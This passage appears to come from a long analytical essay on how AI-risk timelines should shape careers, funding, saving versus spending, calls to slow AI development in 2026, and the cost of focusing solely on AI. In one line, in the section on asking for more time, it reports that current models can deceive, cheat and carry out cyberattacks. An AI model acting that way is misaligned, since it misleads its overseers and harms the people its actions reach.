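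The multipliers come from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and tlevin admits that they could be completely wrong. But the conclusion holds even with a multiplier much lower than three. With the same 40% boost, the degree isn't worthwhile if work before 2029 is more than 1.2 times as effective as work in the following eight years. If the multiplier is three, the degree has to double its holder's effectiveness to be worthwhile. Few master's degrees do that, but a first degree might, as might the training that turns a programmer into a safety researcher.

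The two calculations support different conclusions partly because Taylor and MacAskill's estimates are about which future to prepare for, while the master's example is about whether to give up two years of work for greater skill. Someone could reasonably skip the degree and spend those two years on a treaty that would matter most in 2035.

### Whether work for an early date keeps its value

So far we have assumed that the researcher's project is useful only if AI arrives on the date she aimed at. But if Greenblatt is right that work for short timelines transfers better to long ones than the reverse, a project aimed at early AI also has some value if AI comes late. This may be the most important part of his argument.

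In the illustration with Taylor's values, the early project scored 0.079 and the later one 0.108. Suppose that if AI comes in 2035, the early project still achieves some fraction of what the later one would have. If the later project would be useless in 2027, the early one is the better choice once that fraction exceeds 27%. If the later project would achieve a fifth as much as the early one in 2027, the fraction has to exceed 42%. A researcher who thinks half her work would carry over should therefore aim at 2027 in either case, even though 2035 is more likely and promises a better future.

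Nobody has measured how much of the work done for short timelines would still be useful if AI came late, and the amount varies with the kind of work. Taylor and MacAskill agree that direct work on short timelines builds a community of researchers who can move to other problems later. A security team, for example, keeps its skills after the deadline passes. They add that people can't always safely postpone work meant for late arrival, so a field that waits until after 2030 to prepare for AI in 2045 may find that it should have started training people in China ten years earlier.

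Delaney similarly argues for starting with the early case, because people who prepare for an early date can change their plans if it passes, while those who prepare for a late one can't get the lost time back. If 100 researchers think AI will arrive in either 5 or 15 years, they can all spend the first five years preparing for early arrival. If AI doesn't come, they still have 1,000 researcher-years for the later date, twice as many as they spent on the early one. This argument works well for problems that many people can tackle at once. It fails if preparing for the later date takes 12 years of consecutive steps, since only 10 years would remain. Delaney makes an exception for work of that kind, such as building a community.

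Work suited to a late arrival is rarely useless if AI comes early. In December 2022, simeon_c's *AGI Timelines in Governance* recommended general community building mainly to people who expected AGI after 2030, because an undergraduate who becomes interested in AI safety may take many years to make her greatest contributions. But a student who became interested then could be a working researcher by the end of 2026. tlevin similarly treats the master's degree as a flexible investment that remains useful if AI doesn't come before 2029. tlevin is more doubtful about technical research for a late arrival, because researchers have to guess what the AIs will be like.

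Some work that assumes AI will come early does harm if AI would otherwise have come late. Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 is an extreme case, since it tried to hasten a technology he now opposes. A company might also rush to build powerful AI because it expects someone else to do so soon and hopes to make it safer. If its forecast was wrong, it can bring the danger forward for everyone.

simeon_c argued that short timelines should make people more willing to take risks. If a crucial new organisation has good but not ideal founders, a funder who expects AGI before 2030 might back them now, while one who expects it later could wait a couple of years for better ones. In a reply, alexrjl said he was extremely worried by such "plays for variance", some of them much riskier than this example, because their costs if AI comes late usually exceed their benefits if it comes early. Consider a campaign that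 would do 10 units of good if AI came early, and 5 units of harm if it came late by making its organisers look foolish. With a 30% chance of early arrival, it gains 3 units and loses 3.5, so the organisers should drop it. With a 40% chance, it gains 4 and loses 3, and is worth running.

simeon_c agreed that large funders should consider the whole range of dates, but thought this too demanding for individuals, who do better to choose a year and try to solve their part of the problem by then. This is reasonable for a safe project and dangerous for a risky one. A person who chooses 2028 for her campaign has in effect set the probability of late arrival to zero, and with it the 5 units of harm.

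Even people who agree about when AI will arrive can disagree about what to do. simeon_c gave a 60% chance that keeping quiet in public about AGI was a better strategy before 2030 than after it, because publicity might draw governments into the race. Soares and Yudkowsky, who also think time may be short, want people to talk about extinction as openly as possible. simeon_c said his advice applied only while governments knew little about AGI, which is largely no longer true. Someone who followed it from 2022 to 2026 would have done nothing to prepare voters for a treaty.

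How much of the effort stays useful if AI comes late also depends on the person. Ord accepts that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but he doesn't want people with a rare chance to build an institution, or to spend a decade rising to a position of influence, to give it up because AI might come first. A security engineer who spends three years preparing for AI that doesn't arrive ends up better at her job, but a sixteen-year-old who leaves school to do the same may lose the education that would have made him useful in 2040. Delaney thinks staff at AI companies and in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on the probabilities.

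## Spending now, saving for later and buying time

A funder who has decided which arrival date to prepare for still has to decide when to spend the money. Forethought's advice to concentrate on dates near 2035, for instance, doesn't settle whether to spend in 2027 or 2033. Saved money earns a return, and in a few years it may fund better research, because researchers will know more about the AIs they are trying to make safe. But it does little about AI risk if the decisive period ends before anyone spends it.

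For a single dollar, the choice depends on three numbers. Let *r* be the yearly return on savings, *k* the yearly change in what a dollar of work achieves, and *h* the chance that the decisive period ends during the year. Better knowledge raises *k*, and other donors lower it by taking the best opportunities. Saving for a year beats spending if

(1 − *h*) × (1 + *r*) × (1 + *k*) > 1

If savings return 8.5% a year and a dollar achieves as much later as it does now, saving is better than spending now as long as *h* is below about 7.8%. If each year's delay also makes the work 10% more effective, the limit rises to about 16%.

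Ord's median of 2038 implies an average *h* of roughly 6%, so a donor who shares his forecast could reasonably save. If automation ends the decisive period, a 40% chance that AI will do all the research at a leading company by the end of 2028 implies an *h* of about 22% a year, which makes saving much worse than spending now. But tlevin expects people to make many of the important decisions after automation, and saved money could still influence those.

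### A spending model from 2022

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, worked out a full spending schedule for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes of advanced AI. The schedule is for an imagined funder who controls all of the effective altruism community's money for AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well.

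The funder can buy research or influence. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence is control over how other people develop AGI, from personal contacts to laws. If *M* is money, *R* research, *I* influence, and *x_R* and *x_I* the yearly spending on each, then with Cook's best guesses the yearly changes are:

- Money: *rM* − *x_R* − *x_I*
- Research: *x_R*^0.3 − 0.03*R*
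- Influence: *c* × *x_I*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*

The exponents on spending produce diminishing returns. Doubling the budget for research yields 23% more new research, and doubling it for influence yields 15% more new influence. Research slowly becomes outdated. Influence loses half its value in under three years, because a company where the funder has friends may fall behind. The factor *c* falls as more people compete to influence AI developers.

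Research and influence together make up preparedness:

preparedness = (*γR*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*I*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *γ* is the relative importance of research, and *ρ* measures how easily one can replace the other. With a low *ρ*, brilliant research is of little use if no AI company will adopt it. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve like Delaney's, so extra preparedness raises it most when the outcome is in doubt. The model averages this chance over all possible arrival dates and discounts it by 2% a year, mainly to allow for other disasters.

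Cook and Corlouer tried three timelines and three levels of difficulty. The chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 was 25% for an easy problem, 10% for a medium one and 4% for a hard one. The model recommended spending these shares of the funder's capital each year until 2030:

| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
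| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

(The ranges are there because the article gives slightly different figures in different places.)

An earlier AGI date always raises spending when the problem is easy or medium, and raises it most sharply when the problem is hard. A harder problem can itself raise or lower spending, depending on how far off AGI is. If AGI is far off, a funder facing a hard problem should save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. If AGI is near, the funder has no time to save and should spend quickly.

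The spending schedule also matters more when AGI is near. For a problem of medium difficulty and a median AGI date of 2030, the best schedule does 39% better than spending 4% of capital every year. For a hard problem and a median of 2050, it does less than 2% better, so a funder in that position loses little by getting the timing wrong.

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was spending at most 3% a year, and tentatively recommended at least 5%. When Cook later allowed nearly all the inputs to vary, the best simple plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are much lower than 35%, and probably a better guide for someone who doesn't know which row of the table is right.

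The model's 40 or so inputs are rough. Cook wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The model also leaves out research that other people would do anyway, which he and Corlouer considered its biggest weakness. And it assumes that the community's money would keep growing, at first by 20% a year. More than half of the $32.3 billion they counted was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. The risk of losing savings in a bankruptcy like this makes saving less attractive.

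The model's timelines date from October 2022, when the Metaculus median for AGI was 2040. The recommended rate depends on how far away AGI is, and the model's three medians were 8, 18 and 28 years away. Measured from the end of 2026, Kokotajlo's 2030 is closer than the nearest of these, Ord's 2038 falls between the first and second, and the surveyed experts' 2050 falls between the second and third. Forecasts like Kokotajlo's therefore push the recommended rate towards the top of the table or beyond it, while the experts' forecast still supports a rate nearer 10%. The community also has more money now, and in the model a richer funder spends a larger share of its capital.

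The chance to fund a last-minute effort is a weak reason to save. Cook and Corlouer added a "fire alarm" to their model, after which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive. If the funder can spend 10% of its money in the last six months, the model's result improves by 36%. But the alarm also made it better to spend more beforehand. They assumed that doubling last-minute research spending would yield only about 4% more research, because few people would have the access and skill to do any, and those few would need earlier work to build on.

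### Patience

The economist Philip Trammell has made the best-known case for saving in his work on patient philanthropy. A patient philanthropist values good done in a century as much as good done today, discounting it only for the risk that something will make the money useless by then. Most donors and governments are less patient and spend early, so a patient philanthropist can collect interest and later fund the work they have neglected.

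If the value of each year's spending rises with the logarithm of the amount spent, the best plan is to spend a fixed share of the remaining money each year, equal to the rate at which the funder discounts the future. A patient philanthropist with a discount rate of 0.5% should spend 0.5% a year. The rate of return doesn't affect this share, because a higher return makes later budgets larger but also makes each later dollar worth less. If there is also a 10% chance each year that AI will settle the future, the discount rate rises to about 10.5%, and the same philanthropist should spend about 10.5% a year, about twenty times the original share.

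In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, William MacAskill gives another reason to think that the best opportunities lie ahead. He asks when a donor who cares about the long-term future would most want an extra unit of resources to go directly into work. If civilisation may last for thousands of centuries, it would be a remarkable coincidence if that time were this century. Suppose there will be 1,000 centuries, each equally likely to be the most influential, and that the evidence about AI is 100 times as likely if ours is the most influential as it is otherwise. The probability that it is ours then rises from 0.1% to only about 9%. MacAskill also argues that people have kept learning which problems matter. An altruist in 1600 would have made poor choices about the long-term future, and people in 2400 may think we did too.

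However, the assumption that every century is equally likely to be the most influential is open to dispute. Humanity can go extinct or give up control to AI only once, and anyone who lives after that has little left to decide, so early centuries are more likely to be decisive than late ones. Even a donor who doesn't live in the most influential century is right to spend now if she doubts that her money would reach a more influential one.

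At 5% interest, a dollar grows to about $131 in a century. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that it becomes useless, its expected value is still about $119. If the chance is 5% a year, its expected value is 78 cents. Saving is therefore better than spending now only if the yearly chance of missing the decisive period is lower than the return on savings plus the gain from better knowledge. If that chance is 10% or 20%, only very fast learning would justify saving for long.

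A patient donor can also invest in people instead of shares. In a second model, Cook and Corlouer divided resources into those that grow, such as skills and trust, and short-lived direct work. With a 2030 median, they recommended using up 5–10% of the growing stock each year on direct work, compared with no more than about 3% for the later medians, so most of the stock would keep growing for a while even with the early date.

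### Asking for more time

Cook and Corlouer assumed that the funder could not change when AGI would arrive. They doubted that anyone they could fund would delay it enough to matter, especially if it was coming soon. In 2026, people with far more control over the timing began asking for a delay.

The staff statement calling for tools to pace AI research appeared on 28 July under the title "Pacing the Frontier". Its signers reportedly included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers didn't yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself.

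They asked the government because a company that slows down alone may fall behind a less cautious rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Two companies might both prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but race anyway because neither can check what the other is doing. Better inspection could make a joint slowdown possible without changing what either company wants.

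In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and asked for a slowdown. He argued that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the AIs of that time would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something to study. This argument uses Hanson's reason for waiting to support a delay. If safety work becomes more productive as AI approaches, an extra year is most valuable shortly before AI arrives.

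Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit evaluators too. But Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The United States and China still set up a hotline for AI incidents, and the White House signed a voluntary accord with the leading American companies.

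More detailed proposals followed in November. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that Pachocki proposed a shared ceiling on capability, which companies would not pass until they could monitor their models better. One measure he suggested was perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. But companies test on different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured earlier. OpenAI adopted the general idea on 30 November. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* quotes no date or ceiling from the company's essay, which also says that people must keep building smarter AI.

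On the same day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Anthropic itself would wait 14 days as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and that the delay had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

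### How much time this buys

These measures gain much less than a year or two. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates their effects with the AI Futures Project's model. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Postponing one training run by six weeks while other research continues would gain two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this gain.

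The thinking behind the 14-day wait angers Olle Häggström, who in September had compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says he should have written 85 instead of 50. Even if six more generations of models came before the danger point, as he supposes, the waits would total only 12 weeks. Lifland views the experiment more favourably, because it lets a company practise a method it could later extend.

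Lifland and his colleagues think making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so they want AI companies to pause research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, the companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the lead. Soares and Yudkowsky's proposed halt needs a similar agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would still oppose a pause that included everyone. This is a fair request, because a donor could help make a global pause feasible but would waste her money trying to persuade companies that would reject even a global pause.

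### What delay costs

Bostrom once argued that a small reduction in existential risk was worth millions of years of delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) examines delay from the perspective of people already alive. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, which here is ordinary ageing and illness. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes Bostrom's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

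The figures in this rough calculation are not Bostrom's. About 0.7% of the world's people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile for people alive today only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A two-year delay that cut the risk from 20% to 15% would be worthwhile for them, because the risk would fall by five points while about 1.4% of people died. Another 20 years of delay that cut the risk from 2% to 1% would not be, because the risk would fall by only one point while about 14% died. Someone who gives future generations full weight would accept both delays.

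The paper finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For many of the assumptions it tries, the best course is to develop AGI quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. The abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this kind of case for acceleration abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom's conclusion depends on taking the viewpoint of existing people, and in a reply to readers of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that this viewpoint is the correct one. He also accepts that the best date could be decades later if ordinary medicine found a way to slow ageing.

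Bostrom's schedule would also be hard to carry out, because the pause would come just when the AI was most valuable and a rival might be weeks behind. A badly run pause can do harm, for example by stopping careful companies while others catch up. Governments would therefore need inspectors and an agreement in place before the pause began, so even someone who accepts Bostrom's analysis has reason to pay for these tools now.

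### Urgent work for a later date

Delay gives every researcher in the field more time. If 1,100 people work on AI safety at $200,000 a year each, an extra year provides work that would otherwise cost $220 million. Suppose a $20 million campaign for better inspection has a 10% chance of causing a one-year delay. On average, it gains $22 million worth of research, slightly more than it costs. With a 1% chance, it gains only about a tenth of its cost, so Cook and Corlouer's doubts about delay still matter.

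The comparison leaves out things money can't buy, such as the time needed for research steps that must be done one after another. Delaying AI also makes slow projects like Ord's book more worthwhile, because AI is less likely to arrive before they are finished. Students would have time to finish their doctorates, and governments would have time to train the inspectors that a long agreement would need.

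Donors can pay for some of this directly. METR accepted no fee from Anthropic for its assessment, so evaluators who want to stay independent in this way need other funders. The money is most useful before companies and governments settle how inspection will work, so giving is urgent even for a donor who cares mainly about the 2040s.

Success would also change what she should do with the rest of her money. If a slowdown reduced the yearly chance of missing the decisive period from 20% to 5%, savings that earn 8.5% would go from losing about 13% of their expected value each year to gaining about 3%. She could therefore spend heavily on buying time in 2027, then go back to saving if it worked.

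## What giving AI all the attention would cost

A donor who spends heavily in 2027 on buying time has less to give to everything else that year. There are also only so many staff and students, and legislators have limited time. How much this matters depends on what people stop doing to focus on AI risk, and on what happens if seed AI takes decades to arrive.

### A careers adviser that chose AI

80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) describes a case of near-exclusive focus on AI. The careers organisation had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it also advised people on pandemics, nuclear war and factory farming. In 2025 it decided to put nearly all its new effort into helping the arrival of AGI go well. It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought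 people had limited time to influence AGI before laws and norms settled, and that it had too few staff to cover AI well while still writing about everything else.

The organisation's old articles stayed online, but it planned little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. The change was smaller where work on other causes didn't compete with work on AI. Listing a global health job takes almost nothing away from the AI jobs on the same page, whereas writing an article on global health takes time that could go to AI. The organisation judges new projects by how much they help AI go well, so work on engineered pathogens can still qualify. It admitted that other causes would become more neglected, and it still doesn't think that everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI.

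When 80,000 Hours announced the decision on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that the organisation had spent thirteen years building trust and a prominent website, and that smaller projects couldn't quickly replace it as an adviser on many causes. The reader argued that if transformative AI was five years away, experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics needed to do their best work now, even if they didn't believe in short timelines. The reader wanted a separate AI organisation under a new name. 80,000 Hours replied that it had to decide what to do with its existing staff and website, and that its "next marginal efforts" were best focused on AI.

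That reply applies premise 4 to one organisation, and it covers only half of the comparison. 80,000 Hours is a small part of the total effort on AI risk, so its extra work hardly lowers the returns there. But it probably provided a large part of the careers advice available in some of the fields it left. Suppose it used to bring 30 people a year into AI safety and 10 into preventing nuclear war, and that it can now bring 40 into AI safety. Ten more people are a small addition to a field of more than 1,000, but if only 15 people a year had been entering the nuclear field, losing 10 would cut that number by two thirds. The move could still be right if AI is the much greater danger, but the loss to other fields is larger than the number of people involved suggests.

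A commenter called untanglerfish asked 80,000 Hours to commit in advance to returning to a broad focus if, for example, AI failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. The organisation had promised only to look for signs that its plan was going wrong. It has since changed its forecast. Its page referred to AGI by 2030 until January 2026, and now refers to AGI within the next decade. The organisation considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, and gives neither period more than a 50% chance. It has kept its strategy, which is reasonable for a group that already ranked AI first when it expected AGI much later. But keeping the strategy after the forecast changed makes it harder to say what evidence would reverse the decision.

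Others complained that 80,000 Hours was treating the question of which problem matters most as settled. Arden Koehler answered that people and organisations have always needed some intermediate goal. That is true, but an organisation that stops studying other problems is less likely to notice if one of them becomes more important.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics think that the focus on AGI also displaces other work on AI. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp work at AlgorithmWatch, which investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. Their paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus. They argue that people who treat AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it. They also object to multiplying a guessed probability of extinction by the number of people who might ever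 live, because the result outweighs any present harm. And they think the focus suits AI companies, which can fund research on a future catastrophe without giving up any profit today.

The first objection applies better to company executives than to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to forbid superintelligence. The second is stronger, since the probabilities are personal judgements rather than measured frequencies. The paper's most interesting argument is that human rights violations weaken democracy, which leads to failures of cooperation and leaves the world unable to deal with existential threats. Loi and colleagues accept that this needs more evidence. If they are right, someone who cares only about extinction still has a reason to protect courts and elections, because an AI treaty depends on governments that can keep their promises.

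An exclusive focus on the risks from seed AI would displace work like AlgorithmWatch's. The organisation tested chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation in Germany and Switzerland, and found that the safeguards often failed to recognise regional candidates. It also investigates algorithmic discrimination and the working conditions of people who train AI.

Loi and colleagues cite the $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety as evidence that resources are flowing away from fighting discrimination. This shows that long-term safety has rich supporters, but not that they would otherwise have spent the money on fighting discrimination, since they might have bought malaria nets instead.

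The complaint that talk of future AI risks distracts from present ones is older than *Big bang, low bar*. The paper quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The AI Now Institute makes a similar complaint about AI companies, saying that their promise that AGI is just over the horizon tilts many debates in their favour.

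In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the topic would differ between groups.

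Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant it would be. The existential headlines raised AI's perceived capability of causing an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effects on ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, were less consistent:

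| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
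| Their likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

(The adjustment allows for the number of hypotheses tested. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.)

Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the distraction charge. It narrowly missed significance after the adjustment and did not recur in the larger June sample. People in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Worry about extinction therefore doesn't seem to displace worry about bias, at least in the minutes after someone reads a few headlines.

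However, these participants could rate every danger a 10, while a parliament with time for one AI bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. The experiments weaken the claim that talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms. They are much weaker evidence about whether it diverts money and legislators' time, where an exclusive focus on AI risk would do the most harm.

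Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and misjudge exponential growth. Public concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health than when they are about extinction. A movement that dropped those subjects might lose supporters it needs for a treaty. Soares and Yudkowsky would answer that people who join over job losses may settle for laws that do nothing to stop superintelligence, and both arguments could be right.

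### What one century's safety is worth

Bostrom's argument implies that all these losses, even if real, are trivial compared with the value of the whole future. David Thorstad challenges this conclusion in *High risk, low reward* without questioning the use of expected value or the importance of future people.

In his simplest model, every century of human existence is worth *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

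*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the later ones, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

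*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

On this model, the value of halving this century's risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Cutting it from 20% to 10% is worth half a century, and so is cutting it from 2% to 1%. When the risk is high, there is more danger to remove now, but also less future to save, because the same danger returns in every later century. Removing all of this century's risk gains only one century. Thorstad notes that a project that cuts the risk by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century, and that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

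Pessimism about risk gives even less support for reducing it if we measure the reduction in percentage points. Lowering the risk by one point is worth 0.01 × *v*/*r*, which is half a century if the risk is 2% but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20%.

Larger future populations don't by themselves make reducing risk now astronomically valuable. Thorstad also considers a model in which the value of each century grows with the square of its distance from now. If risk stays at 20% a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 4.5 times the value of the present century. Settling the Virgo Supercluster would take far more than a thousand centuries, and at that level of risk the chance of surviving even a thousand is about one in 10⁹⁷.

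The value of reducing risk becomes astronomical only if risk is high now and then falls to a very low level. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. If the perilous period lasts *N* centuries and the risk afterwards is *q* per century, nearly all the gain comes from

*f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*

This is the extra chance of surviving the present century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the rest of the perilous period, multiplied by the value of a safe future. With a perilous risk of 20% and a project that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, Thorstad's results include:

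| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

He compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and a long life follows, she should spend a great deal on surviving it. If it lasts all year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and should try to enjoy the days she has.

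### Whether a safe superintelligence would end the danger

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting risk to fall. One is that humanity will become wiser and more united. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a world government would protect at most about 20 times as many citizens as each of them does. That might make reducing risk 20 times as important to it, which is far less than the hypothesis requires. Another reason is that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they have sometimes done with pollution. Thorstad replies that the worst risks come more from new technology than from consumption, and that safety research can create dangers too. For example, a method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it.

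He mentions a third possibility, the Singularitarian premise that AI might end the perilous period, but leaves it for others to assess. In 2001, Yudkowsky expected a safe AI to protect people from nanotechnology, and a superintelligence that could do that might also stop engineered plagues and nuclear wars. If it arrived within the century, *N* would be 1. Cutting the present risk by a tenth would then be worth about 20 centuries if the later risk were 0.1%, and 200 if it were 0.01%. Much of the enormous value that people attach to making seed AI safe therefore comes from the belief that it would be decisive.

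The premise is plausible for particular dangers, but it requires much more than protection from them. A risk of 0.01% per century means that civilisation lasts a million years on average. During that time the superintelligence would have to keep its goals while redesigning itself, avoid or win any conflict with other AIs, and never help a dictator take permanent control. Taylor and MacAskill, whose estimates include the risk of extreme concentration of power, don't expect things to go nearly that well just because people avoid an AI takeover. A treaty that halts AI can't make the premise true either, because it may lower the risk while it lasts but doesn't end the perilous period.

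Lasting safety doesn't have to be probable for reducing risk now to be very valuable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a safe superintelligence lowers later risk to 0.01%, and a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then still worth about 20 centuries. Even a 0.05% chance of lasting safety doubles the value in the simple model. Thorstad's objection is therefore strongest for people who are almost sure such safety is impossible, or who refuse to let small, invented probabilities decide what they do. Loi and colleagues belong to the second group.

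Even if seed AI is coming soon, AI doesn't automatically take priority over every other existential risk. If a pandemic killed everyone in 2035, nobody would live to benefit from a safe superintelligence in 2040. Reducing the risk of extinction by pandemic before then by one percentage point is worth as much as reducing the risk from AI by one point. AI deserves priority only if an extra dollar or year of work reduces the risk from AI by more than it would reduce other risks. The reader who wanted 80,000 Hours to keep advising people on nuclear weapons and pandemics can therefore still want that while accepting everything the Singularitarians believe about seed AI.

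### How much of GDP

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much society should spend on AI risk if it cares only about people alive today. He starts from the roughly 4% of GDP that the United States gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. By that standard, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per capita.

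What society should actually spend also depends on how much risk the money removes. If *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, the best share satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *L*

Here *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk itself, and *L* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. Jones first tries deliberately low figures, with *η* at 0.01, *δ* at 1% and *L* at 180. Multiplying them gives 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of its income to reduce the risk.

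His full model assumes a 1% chance of extinction in ten years' time. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best plan in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Spending more isn't worthwhile because the returns diminish. The first 8% of GDP a year removes about 43% of the removable risk, the next 8% removes another 24%, and the 8% after that only 14%. Each further cut in consumption also hurts people more than the last.

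Jones then ran ten million simulations with different inputs. On average, the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly when the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. Raising the highest possible risk from 2% to 10% increased the average to 20.7%. In the main version of the model, also counting one future generation as large as the present one raised the best share from 15.8% to 29.5%.

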